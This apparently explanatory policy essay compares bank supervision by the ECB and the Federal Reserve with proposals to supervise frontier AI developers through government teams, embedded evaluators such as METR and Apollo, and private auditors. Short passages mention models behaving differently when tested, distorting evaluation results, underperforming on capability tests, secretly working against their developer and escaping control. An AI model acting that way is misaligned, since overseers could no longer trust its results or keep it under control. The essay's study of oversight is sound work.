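An add-on can reflect supervisors' judgment of how a bank behaves, as well as a calculation of its likely losses. In the 2025 review, the ECB decided that six banks had made too little progress in managing their loans to heavily indebted companies, and it gave each a separate add-on of between 0.1% and 0.2%.

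Raising a bank's capital requirement often has only a modest effect, though. Deutsche Bank had 13.92% common equity in mid-2026 against a requirement of 11.07% for 2027, so an extra fifth of a percentage point would not have forced it to act immediately. Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, said in November 2026 that capital requirements were not currently limiting banks' lending, according to Reuters' *EZB* (2026). The average requirement and guidance for common equity is 11.3% for 2027, compared with 11.2% for 2026.

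### Repairs that capital cannot make

More capital helps a bank survive a loss, but it does not fix a faulty computer system or make a passive board act. The ECB addresses these problems with what it calls qualitative measures, which serve roughly the same purpose as the Federal Reserve's matters requiring attention and range from recommendations to binding orders. In 2026 it imposed new measures on 78 banks. According to trend's *EZB*, 33% of them concerned credit risk, 24% governance and 12% operational risk. If a bank does not act, the ECB can escalate to an order and then to repeated fines until the bank complies.

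The number of new measures fell by about half between 2025 and 2026, after the ECB told its teams to concentrate on the most serious weaknesses and deal with lesser ones more simply. The fall therefore does not mean that the banks had half as many problems. Bentzien also reports that 92% of the banks had shortcomings in cybersecurity, the management of outside suppliers, or controls on their technology.

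Some problems take years to fix even when the supervisor has all the legal power it needs. Many large banks struggle to collect reliable figures on their own risks because their data is spread across incompatible systems. The ECB published its expectations on this in May 2024. In 2025 it still found too little progress, so it demanded timetables with interim deadlines and imposed binding measures where earlier measures had failed. By then senior managers had taken responsibility for the problem, but the 2026 review again found poor data and too much manual work.

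### The reform of the review

After independent experts assessed the SREP in 2023, the ECB began reforming it in 2024 and planned to finish in 2026. Besides lengthening assessment periods, it has shortened its decisions and given supervisors more freedom to leave minor risks alone. In 2025 the decisions came out six weeks earlier than in previous years. The last large change is a simpler method for setting the Pillar 2 requirement.

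These changes make the process quicker, but they are not evidence that it makes banks safer. The ECB acknowledges that this is hard to establish because the results of supervision may not appear in any data, may take a long time to arrive, and may depend on events outside the supervisor's control. In 2025 it developed a framework for evaluating its own work, which requires teams to state before they start what they want to change at a bank and how they would recognise the change. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) also reviewed euro-area supervision in 2025, and the ECB describes the IMF's conclusions as positive overall.

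### The European and American designs side by side

The Federal Reserve and the ECB both try to stop a standing team from having too much influence. The Federal Reserve's dedicated team may carry out examinations itself, but its routine monitoring normally leads to no findings. At the ECB, someone outside the team leads inspections, but the team's work from its own offices can also lead to demands on the bank. Inspections and model investigations produced almost 63% of the ECB's new measures in 2025, and other supervisory work produced the rest.

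The United Kingdom supervises large banks continuously without permanently stationing supervisors inside them. The Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, works from its own offices, using regular data and meetings with executives and directors. When it wants a closer look, it can require a bank to pay for a report by an outside specialist, such as an accounting firm.

Supervisory decisions involve more people at the ECB than at the Federal Reserve, where the chair of one operating committee gives final approval to the ratings of all eight banks. The joint supervisory team prepares a proposal, the Supervisory Board approves a draft, and the decision takes effect unless the ECB's Governing Council objects. The Supervisory Board includes a supervisor from every participating country as well as the ECB's own members. To save time, the ECB delegates simpler matters to its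 senior managers, who took 1,395 of its 2,549 decisions on individual banks in 2025. A bank can ask an independent panel to review a decision. The panel gave five opinions in 2025 and each time recommended leaving the decision unchanged.

The Federal Reserve's judgement of a bank ends in a confidential rating. The ECB also keeps its scores for individual banks confidential, but it can turn its judgement into a capital requirement and publish that. Every bank it supervised agreed to let it publish the requirement for 2026, so investors can see that the ECB sets a higher requirement for Deutsche Bank than for Commerzbank. An overseer of AI developers could easily copy the four-point scale. It could copy the capital add-on only if somebody found a quantity that a developer could hold more of to make up for a weakness in its safety work.

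## The case for supervising frontier AI developers like large banks

People who want governments to supervise AI developers as they supervise banks think supervision is useful partly because nobody has found an equivalent of the capital ratio for AI. Officials who don't yet know what rule to write can still learn from inside the companies and use their judgement. The idea goes back at least to *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), in which Markus Anderljung and colleagues proposed that developers register with regulators and report to them. Peter Wills developed it into a full legal argument in *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025). Michael Bennett then argued in an essay on the forum LessWrong that each developer should have its own team of supervisors watching it all the time.

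### Learning first and writing rules later

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, a summary of his article, Wills bases his argument on the two powers that make up supervision: access to non-public information and discretion over how to act on it. Either power is weak without the other. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) compares AI oversight today with bank regulation before 2008 and points out that discovering a risk is not the same as acting on it.

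Wills would begin with a law that bans certain activities, such as training a frontier model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Developers would have to let the officials in, because a company that refused could not legally train its next model. Some writers would start with contracts instead, because legislation is slow. One such proposal, *Who Can Say No?* (2026), concedes that a contract binds only those who sign it, and that lasting oversight will need a statute with licensing, compulsory reporting and sanctions.

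At first the supervisors might do little. They would receive regular reports on what the developer was building, how it kept its systems safe and what its tests had found. They could ask for more information when something worried them, and sit in on internal meetings. If one developer had a good way of testing its models, the supervisors could encourage the others to adopt it. They would delay a release, order changes to a system or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence only if they found a serious risk. They could also help arrange the order in which users get a new capability, so that institutions that public safety depends on have time to prepare.

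Wills prefers this sequence because he thinks detailed rules would soon be out of date, and because many of the worst risks are still speculative. A government that legislated against all of them now might burden the industry unnecessarily. But if it waited for proof, it would have no experienced staff when it came. Supervision lets the government train staff while it is still deciding what to require.

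American bank supervisors now ask about banks' own use of AI in every routine examination, mainly to gather facts, and have so far not required particular practices, according to Tolomia (2026), citing a Reuters report. They could easily start asking because they were already examining the banks.

In *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, Wills recommends supervision only when three conditions hold: no other kind of regulation can achieve the government's aim, the aim matters more than the danger of giving officials so much discretion, and supervision can achieve it. He thinks frontier AI meets all three.

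The first condition commits him to the strong claim that fixed rules, disclosure and liability all fall short. But the third seems to me the hardest to establish, because if a developer doesn't know whether its model is dangerous, supervisors may learn everything the developer knows about it and still not find out.

Advocates could weaken the first condition and ask only whether supervision would be better than what governments will otherwise do. US officials already use a good deal of discretion. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, describes the Trump administration's "voluntary" framework for frontier models as a de facto licensing regime. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the administration regularly prevents releases on criteria it has not specified. Supervisors who had a legal mandate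 and recorded their reasons, as the Federal Reserve's examiners do, would probably be less arbitrary.

### Wills's answers to objections

Wills accepts several criticisms of supervision. Supervisors may become too deferential to the companies, particularly when the companies can offer them much higher salaries, or they may be too zealous and hold back useful products. A company cannot always tell in advance what will satisfy its supervisors. Their access to its secrets makes them a target for hackers, and their remit may gradually spread from catastrophic risks to all kinds of complaints about AI.

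Most of his answers concern the agency's design. He would limit its mandate to the most serious risks and leave the rest to other regulators. He would give it secure systems and adopt banking's safeguards against capture, such as rotating supervisors between companies. He also expects discretion to help, because a supervisor can start with informal guidance and become stricter only if that fails. Companies that are open with their supervisors can then hope for lighter treatment, though this gives them a reason to appear more open than they are.

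To protect security, Bennett says supervisors who need to study a model's internal workings should do so at the developer's offices and not take a copy away. To keep the supervisor's remit from spreading, he suggests making sure that problems such as privacy and discrimination have their own regulators, though he admits that this is difficult.

Wills accepts that governments are often unwilling to match the industry's pay, but thinks they can still recruit good people by offering them the chance to serve the public and make real decisions. This may well attract people for a few years at a time. But if staff routinely left once they had learned how one developer operates, the supervisor would keep losing the knowledge that is much of the reason for having a permanent team.

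### Why Bennett wants a team for each developer

Bennett accepts Wills's case for supervision and asks how frequent and how specialised it should be. He thinks the image of an inspector with a desk inside the company misleads people. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has such inspectors at power plants, where they need to see the physical process, but most bank supervision can happen at a distance. He expects supervising AI to be more like supervising banks, except when supervisors need to examine a model's internals.

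Bennett treats continuous supervision as a matter of degree. A supervisor may receive reports once a year or every day, and may also use software to monitor a stream of data. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private body that oversees American brokers, uses software to monitor reports of all transactions in US securities markets. An AI supervisor might similarly receive data from a developer's own monitoring systems. But software can only sort through data in a standard form, so it tends to miss whatever nobody thought to record. Bennett therefore also wants officials to make unscheduled inquiries, meet regularly with everyone from directors to technical specialists, and conduct deeper examinations from time to time.

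A dedicated team gets to know one company's technology, habits and important people. The team and the company also know they will deal with each other again. Supervisors who make needless demands can expect less help next time, and a company that hides something can expect a more expensive investigation.

Bennett then explains why banks and nuclear plants are supervised continuously when most industries are not. He finds that continuous supervision is desirable when firms can game fixed reports, their business is hard to understand, and things can go wrong quickly. It is worth the expense when accidents would also do great damage and there are few firms to watch.

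He admits that this method may mislead him. Governments may have adopted these regimes for political rather than good reasons, and he mentions the public's fear of nuclear accidents as a possible example. He thinks nuclear power is arguably over-regulated compared with other industries, judged by costs and benefits alone. And with only two industries to go on, it is hard to know which of the five conditions matter. The fact that large banks have dedicated supervisors is therefore weak evidence that AI developers should have them. The case depends on whether each condition would make such supervisors useful at an AI developer.

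### Gaming, complexity and speed

Bennett worries that firms can game predictable reports, as Tarullo worries that they can game rules. Supervisors who can ask for anything they consider relevant are harder to fool. But Bennett is unsure which features make an industry prone to gaming, or whether AI has any of them beyond the large sums at stake.

Some evidence suggests that fixed reporting duties miss AI incidents. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* discusses two from 2026: a May incident involving RubyGems, a public software repository, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. OpenAI did not report the first to the EU's AI Office and has not said whether it reported the second. LawAI thinks this may be partly because the duty depends on one definition whose scope is unclear. An honest company could read an unclear definition narrowly,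 so this doesn't prove gaming. But a supervisor with a right to information could have asked about the incidents without first settling what the definition meant.

Unlike a bank's loans, an AI model might also behave better if it can tell that someone is testing it. *Who Can Say No?* warns that existing forms of oversight were not built for a system that can read a check and plan around it. Supervisors would therefore have reason to vary their tests and to doubt some of the results they receive, because even an honest developer may pass on results that its own model has distorted.

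The second condition, complexity, also seems to hold. The developers are large companies with millions of customers, and they sell a technology that nobody fully understands. Bank examiners can usually find out from the loan files whether a bank checked its borrowers, but an AI developer's files may not show whether a model would deceive its users in some unusual situation. Supervisors could still usefully learn what the company knows, but they might find that the company also knows too little about its models.

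The argument from speed is probably the strongest of the three. Developers concentrate their safety testing around a model's release, as Bennett points out, but the most serious risks may arise earlier, when a company uses an unreleased model for its own AI research. The model might make its successors less safe or escape the company's control, or somebody might steal it. ARI also says there is already evidence that models can reach dangerous levels of capability in internal use before the public has access to them. Officials who examined models only at release would miss these earlier risks.

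The same argument counts against copying the Federal Reserve exactly, since its examinations take months and its routine monitoring normally doesn't lead to demands on banks. An AI supervisor would need a quicker way to issue instructions when it has a concern.

### What a supervisor would read and do

Bennett would have supervisors start with how well the company manages its own risks, as bank supervisors mostly do. Most large developers publish a safety framework with capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the company has said it will add safeguards or stop. Supervisors might ask who decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, whether the sales department can overrule that person, and whether the company tested the version it released.

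ARI would assess separately whether a developer follows its own framework and whether that framework meets minimum federal standards, since a developer could keep every promise in a weak framework. Under ARI's plan, government testers would test the models while a dedicated team, based on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, examined the developer's safety practices. Testers can find that a model crossed a threshold and the company did nothing, while examiners can find that the company never ran the test.

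Suppose a developer reports that its new model is worse than the last one at breaking into computer networks, though better at every other kind of programming. That might be true, but it is odd enough to justify a closer look. The supervisors could ask the safety team how it got the result, read the test records, and then try to repeat the test themselves. If the result changed when they gave the model more time or better tools, they would learn something about the developer's testing as well as about the model.

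At each stage they would need more sensitive material. Bennett's general rule is that supervisors should have whatever evidence the company's own safety team relies on, or ought to, and more of it when that evidence is important to the claim that a model is safe. This could include:

- the written reasoning that some models produce before they answer;
- logs of a model's outputs, with customers' identities removed;
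- a version of the model without the training that makes it refuse dangerous requests, which shows what it is able to do;
- the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, if tools for interpreting them become good enough to be useful;
- training data, if someone may have tampered with it.

Bennett doubts that supervisors would need to see the training algorithms, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets. Supervisors would still have to check how well the company protects the algorithms, since a thief could use them to build a dangerous model elsewhere. They could do part of this by finding out who has access to an algorithm, which doesn't require seeing the algorithm itself.

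Between examinations, ARI wants developers to report every quarter on how far they have automated their own research. The reports would include the share of computing power spent on autonomous work and the share of the AI's outputs that a human has checked. Developers would have four business days to disclose any important change between reports. If the share of checked outputs suddenly fell from half to a twentieth, for instance, supervisors would know to ask why, though the fall alone would not show that anything had gone wrong. A safety incident report or a whistleblower complaint could also prompt an examination.

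Supervisors would still depend heavily on the company to select and organise what they read. Twenty people cannot read everything that thousands of employees and their AI systems produce. Financial firms have to keep business conversations on company email and phones so that supervisors can review them later, but employees can still talk in person. Bennett replies that evasion is an even bigger problem for regulators with less access. That comparison seems right, but it doesn't establish how much the supervisors would find.

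### Staff, costs and fees

Suppose the government supervised five developers: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. A dedicated team of 15 to 20 people for each developer, like the Federal Reserve's teams in 2014, would require 75 to 100 people in total, not counting subject specialists. If the agency also had five specialist programmes, as the Federal Reserve does, with ten people in each, the total would be 125 to 150.

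This may be an underestimate, because the OCC also examines several of the largest American banks, so the 15 to 20 people were only part of a bank's supervision. But an AI developer is a simpler business than Citigroup, with fewer employees and product lines.

As a rough estimate, if each employee cost the agency $1 million a year, including overheads, a staff of 150 would cost $150 million a year, or $30 million per developer. That budget would allow the agency to pay far more than ordinary government salaries. The ECB's supervision budget works out at only about €6 million for each banking group it directly supervises, but that excludes spending by national authorities, and many of those groups are much smaller than JPMorgan Chase. The estimate for AI also excludes the computing power needed to test models, which could be expensive.

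Whether supervision is worth $150 million a year depends on the fourth condition, high stakes. Bennett assumes, without arguing for it, that AI could do roughly as much harm as a banking collapse or a nuclear accident, if not more. But the financial crisis of 2007–2009 happened, while many of the worst AI harms are, as Wills says, still speculative. The money might still be well spent. If an AI disaster would cost $100 billion, supervision would pay for itself by lowering the annual chance of one by 0.15 percentage points, and Amodei forecast damage in the hundreds of billions. But this calculation ignores the cost of delaying useful products, which could easily exceed the agency's budget.

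The banking analogy may understate the stakes in one respect. *Who Can Say No?* notes that existing forms of oversight dealt with harms that people could mostly undo. A government can put new capital into a failing bank, but it cannot take back a dangerous model once copies have spread.

The fifth condition is that there are few firms to supervise, which AI easily meets for now. Bennett counts three to six American companies at the level where catastrophic risks arise, compared with eight banks in the Federal Reserve's programme and 54 nuclear power plants. With so few firms to supervise, finding 150 suitable people may be a bigger obstacle than paying them. ARI suggests the government could use the special hiring and pay powers of a national laboratory.

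An AI agency could charge the developers it oversees instead of relying on taxpayers. Financial regulators, including the ECB, commonly fund themselves this way. The agency could base each developer's fee on its research spending or use of computing power. If five developers each spent $1 billion a year on research, a budget of $150 million would equal 3% of their combined research spending, and the share would fall as their spending grew.

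Fees would free the agency from yearly arguments over its budget, but they would also make it depend on a few companies. The ECB hardly has this problem because it divides its costs among many banks. The managers of an agency with only five equal payers would know that it would lose a fifth of its income if one of them moved abroad or merged with another. A law could reduce this risk by fixing the agency's total budget and dividing it among whichever developers remained. ARI, which would later let private examiners do some of the work, addresses a related problem by having developers pay their fees into a fund run by the regulator, so that no examiner collects money directly from the company it examines.

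### Which companies to supervise

National banks need a charter, so the OCC knows who they are before it examines them, whereas AI developers can operate without one. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, argues that governments have paid too much attention to the content of rules and too little to the systems for making and applying them, and gives registration of frontier models as an example of what is missing. Even after developers have to register, someone must still decide which ones are important enough for a dedicated supervisory team.

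Wills suggests starting with the companies that build the most capable systems, as measured by computing power or another technical test. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that the law should select companies by their own characteristics instead of those of their models. Their example is a rule covering any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development last year, or plans to this year.

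They object to computing thresholds partly because the computing power used to train a model has become a worse guide to what it can do. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which improves its answers by spending more time on each question, and a smaller version, o1-mini. O1-mini could outperform many leading models at programming and mathematics, yet its training almost certainly used fewer than the 10^26 operations that California legislators had proposed as a threshold that year.

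Training is also hard to measure. Legislators would have to decide whether to count the computing power a developer uses to generate artificial training data or to repeat a failed run. If a model went on learning after its release, they would have to say when its training ended. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't think such questions are unanswerable, but a company could exploit whatever answer the law gave. Applying the law to models only once they proved dangerous wouldn't help either, because developers would then have a reason not to look for danger.

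Their other main argument is that many risks do not come from any single model. A developer might fail to protect a secret algorithm, hire someone who sabotages its safety systems, or quietly abolish a committee meant to prevent such failures. Two models that are fairly safe separately might be dangerous together, if one can act skilfully on its own and the other knows how to make a biological weapon.

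Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI with drugs and banking. A drug does not usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense to approve each drug. But a bank provides its services continuously, and a failure in its procedures can make a safe product risky overnight. They think AI is more like banking, because a developer keeps changing its systems and attackers keep finding new ways to misuse them. If the law covers the company itself, officials can require regular reports without having to decide whether each change has produced a "new" model.

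All this fits supervision well, but Ball and Ramakrishnan do not endorse any particular level of oversight. They say the same approach could support anything from simple disclosure to the kind of constant inspection that nuclear plants face, and that they may disagree with each other about which is best.

Several laws and proposals combine a test of the model with a test of the company. California's frontier AI law, as reproduced by CounselStack, uses both to define large developers.

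| Law or proposal | Which developers it selects |
|---|---|
| Wills | Those training a model above a set amount of computing power |
| California's law, for large developers | Those that trained or began training a model above 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above a set level |
| ARI | Those that trained or began training a model with at least 10^26 operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year |
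| Ball and Ramakrishnan | Those spending more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development |

For now, these tests would probably cover mostly the same leading companies. But if an efficient developer built a very capable model for $300 million using more than 10^26 operations, ARI's test would cover it and the $1 billion test would not. Spending is an imperfect proxy too, although Ball and Ramakrishnan are probably right that it is easier to measure and that legislators would have to revise a spending threshold less often.

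A company might try to avoid the test by dividing its research among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have dealt with this tactic before, and that banking law already has tests for whether one company controls another. An attempt would also be easy to notice because there are so few firms at the frontier. Google and Meta raise the opposite problem, since most of their business is unrelated to frontier models. The law would have to let supervisors follow an AI risk anywhere in the company without giving them authority over its advertising business.

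Ball and Ramakrishnan take more seriously the possibility that dangerous capabilities will spread to many smaller developers. They think the leading companies would still need special attention, but admit they have no very good answer for the rest. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would sort developers into three categories, according to the forum post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Bennett also thinks a tiered system might become necessary. Supervising even ten developers would take 150 to 200 people for the dedicated teams alone. ARI expects that the government could keep enough expertise to judge examinations but might not have enough examiners to do them all. It would therefore let accredited private organisations do some of the examining.

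## The case for outside evaluators and auditors instead of government supervisors

ARI would let accredited private organisations examine AI developers, but under a government supervisor. Other proposals start with the private organisations and add a supervisor later or not at all. The best known is Amodei's plan to place outside evaluators, called embedded evaluators, inside every developer. He committed Anthropic to the plan in September 2026. Amodei wants the evaluators to check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and assess both how it trains its models and the finished product. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said his company would also admit evaluators with employee-like access.

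Amodei wants governments to require other developers to admit evaluators, and in November he listed auditing and embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. But The Indian Express reports that he also thinks companies should start on their own, because laws take time and AI is moving fast. For now, the evaluators are working without government backing.

### What the evaluators may see and publish

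By mid-October, the nonprofit METR had six people working inside Anthropic. They have desks, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They are not allowed to see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for its rivals, but may share it after an internal review if the matter is important enough.

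Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in a few narrow categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the missing text. The evaluators had to negotiate for these terms. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators published, according to sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions.

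Other evaluators at Anthropic have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator and says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

METR's *Featured Research* says that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although developers give it access to their models and let it use them for free. Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic and Accenture already had a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against such ties. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's money, but it could lose a valuable partner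 if it wrote a damaging report.

OpenAI began with a three-week pilot in the summer. METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher, and OpenAI had both researchers accompanied on site. Soni and Mehraj write in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that the evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary, and could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

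On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the main terms.

| Evaluator | What it will assess | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, ending in two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
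| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

Thezvi welcomes these agreements but argues they fall well short of Altman's pledge. The projects are short, the evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal chat, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which is the first job Amodei gives to embedded evaluators.

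Apollo also may not publish what an OpenAI employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an employee said that the company had skipped a test, Apollo could look for records of the test. Without those records or OpenAI's confirmation, Apollo could report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. However, OpenAI cannot redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

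Employees may also hesitate to talk to outside evaluators. OpenAI fired three employees in October, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says they broke its rules on sensitive information. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to third parties.

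### The White House Accord and the state schemes

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to control how its models behave in training and use, and to have an internal team check that the controls work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. A committee of independent directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

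A large bank is organised in much the same way, with risk managers, internal auditors, an outside accounting firm and an audit committee of the board, but it also has a government supervisor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord appoints no government auditor and prescribes no testing method. The companies are left to meet and develop standards together. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and help write the standard that the auditor applies.

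The accord is also unenforceable. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). The text says only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

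Some state legislators want legislation rather than promises alone. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits of frontier developers from 2028. California's AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also take complaints about their conduct. The original 2025 version of California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models. Certification would have been voluntary, but certified developers would have had a defence in lawsuits over injuries their models caused.

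The defence would give developers a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to seek it from whichever body granted it most easily. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's June framework would address this "evaluator shopping" by having evaluators rated and assigned to developers. Developers would also have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them within six months of the rules taking effect. These requirements are stricter than Anthropic's current practice of choosing its own evaluators.

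### Why start with private evaluators

Few people know how to test whether an AI model is hiding something, and many of them already work at organisations like METR and Apollo. An agency that wanted 150 specialists would have to recruit from the same small group. METR has also reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the past year, so it already knows something about how the company argues that its models are safe.

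These reviews have sometimes been critical. In May 2026, METR examined Anthropic's argument about the risks of AI automating AI research and found that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, the framing of its questions and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR did not show that the model was dangerous, but it publicly criticised a weak argument for safety, much as a good bank examiner would have done in private.

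Private evaluators can also start quickly. METR was working inside Anthropic about five weeks after Amodei's essay appeared, but the Illinois audits will not begin for more than a year. If Amodei's six-to-twelve-month forecast is even roughly right, a government supervisor that started work in 2028 would be too late.

Using private evaluators also avoids giving wide discretion to a new agency, whose remit might then expand. And a company may be franker with a nonprofit than with officials who might use what they learned for another purpose. ARI's complaint that the administration blocks releases without specifying its criteria makes this worry more plausible.

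Publication is perhaps the most underrated advantage of outside evaluators. Because bank supervision is confidential, outsiders can seldom tell whether examiners reasoned well. Researchers can check METR's published reviews for mistakes, and other developers can learn from the reviews. Publication matters more in AI than in banking because experts agree much less about what makes a good safety test.

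These are all good reasons to use private evaluators, but most are not reasons to do without a government supervisor. For example, an agency could hire METR as a contractor. The argument from speed is only a reason for evaluators to begin before a law passes.

### An evaluator compared with a bank examiner

METR's team at Anthropic is the most favourable case for comparison, since no other evaluator has comparable terms.

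| | METR's evaluators at Anthropic | Federal Reserve examiners at a large bank |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Anthropic invites them | The Federal Reserve assigns them |
| Pay | METR takes no payment from Anthropic | The Federal Reserve pays them, and by law charges large banks for the cost |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's risk teams see, with some exceptions | The bank's records, including its customers' loan files |
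| Confidentiality | They publish, with narrow redactions | They keep their findings secret |
| Power to compel | None | They can demand documents, and the Federal Reserve can order repairs |

The case for outside evaluators is weakest on how they are appointed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei's company is preparing to sell shares to the public while it leads the race he wants to slow, and doubts that the industry should police itself. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues more bluntly that METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, too few staff and too many personal ties to the developers. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

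METR's review in May was a meaningful check on one of Anthropic's arguments, so Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR cannot be a meaningful check at all. But that review came after Anthropic had published its report. An evaluator that objected just before a profitable release would strain its relationship with Anthropic far more, and no such case has yet shown how Anthropic would react.

Banks also pay for their own supervision, so it counts less against evaluators that developers pay them. But a developer can cut an evaluator's fee when it dislikes a finding, or hire a gentler evaluator, and a bank can do neither with its supervisor. METR avoids this danger by refusing developers' money, but it must then find funding elsewhere if it wants to grow. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that evaluators need a viable business model and do not yet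 have one.

METR would have to grow. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," the security executive Jacob Krell said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects a team that small to find real problems in the areas it has time to examine and to miss others. The Federal Reserve's dedicated teams were roughly three times as large in 2014 and had specialists to help them.

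METR's access to ordinary working material may be as good as a bank examiner's, or better. Anthropic encourages its employees to treat METR's evaluators as colleagues, and few banks would say the same of Federal Reserve examiners. But examiners have a legal advantage with privileged documents. Under a 2006 statute, a bank can show its supervisor a lawyer's confidential advice without losing the right to withhold it from everyone else. Anthropic would have no such protection if it showed METR similar advice, so it has a sound reason to refuse even if it has nothing to hide.

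Bank examiners can also insist on access, because obstructing a federal bank examination is a crime. A developer that withheld information from an embedded evaluator would at most be breaking a contract.

Working for a government does not by itself give an evaluator this power. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found a way around them after six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but the Institute could not run tests to verify the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The Institute had expertise and official status but no legal right to see the final version, so in practice it was in much the same position as METR.

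### What private auditors do for banks

Banking also has a large amount of private oversight, and parts of it work well. Internal auditors are the bank's employees, but they report to its board and check the work of other departments. The Federal Reserve relies on their checks only if it judges the audit department effective, so a bank with a lenient department can get a worse rating and more visits from examiners. No official grades the internal team in the White House Accord, so its quality will depend heavily on the board.

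External auditors are closer to Accenture's position, because the bank hires and pays them. Laws limit the resulting conflict of interest. Since 2002 a public board has inspected the firms that audit American listed companies, and Congress has barred those firms from selling many other services to the companies they audit. In Britain, a bank's auditors must tell the regulator about anything they find that is significant to the regulator's work. An auditor under pressure from a client can therefore point to a legal duty, which a METR evaluator could not do.

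Even a properly independent auditor assesses only what it is asked to assess. KPMG approved Silicon Valley Bank's accounts on 24 February 2023, and the bank failed two weeks later. Accounting rules allowed the bank to record many of its bonds at roughly what it had paid for them, although rising interest rates had made them worth much less. KPMG could therefore approve the accounts without judging whether the bank would survive if its depositors left. An AI auditor who checked only whether a developer had followed its own safety framework could likewise approve one whose framework was inadequate.

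Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, British supervisors can order a review of a bank by an outside firm, often an accounting or consulting firm. The supervisor decides what the firm should investigate and either appoints it or approves the bank's choice. The bank pays, has to cooperate, and cannot keep the report from the supervisor. This gives the supervisor outside expertise without a permanent staff for every subject. METR could do very similar work for an AI supervisor, and the scope would no longer depend on what the developer agreed to.

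Official backing does not guarantee an honest report. In 2014 New York's financial regulator found that the consulting firm PwC had weakened a report on a Japanese bank's payments involving countries under US sanctions, removing a warning after pressure from the bank. The bank had given the report to regulators. PwC paid $25 million and accepted a two-year ban on new consulting work at institutions the regulator supervised. The regulator had not prevented the deception, but it had the legal power to investigate the changes and punish the firm. It is hard to see who would find out if Accenture softened a report on Anthropic.

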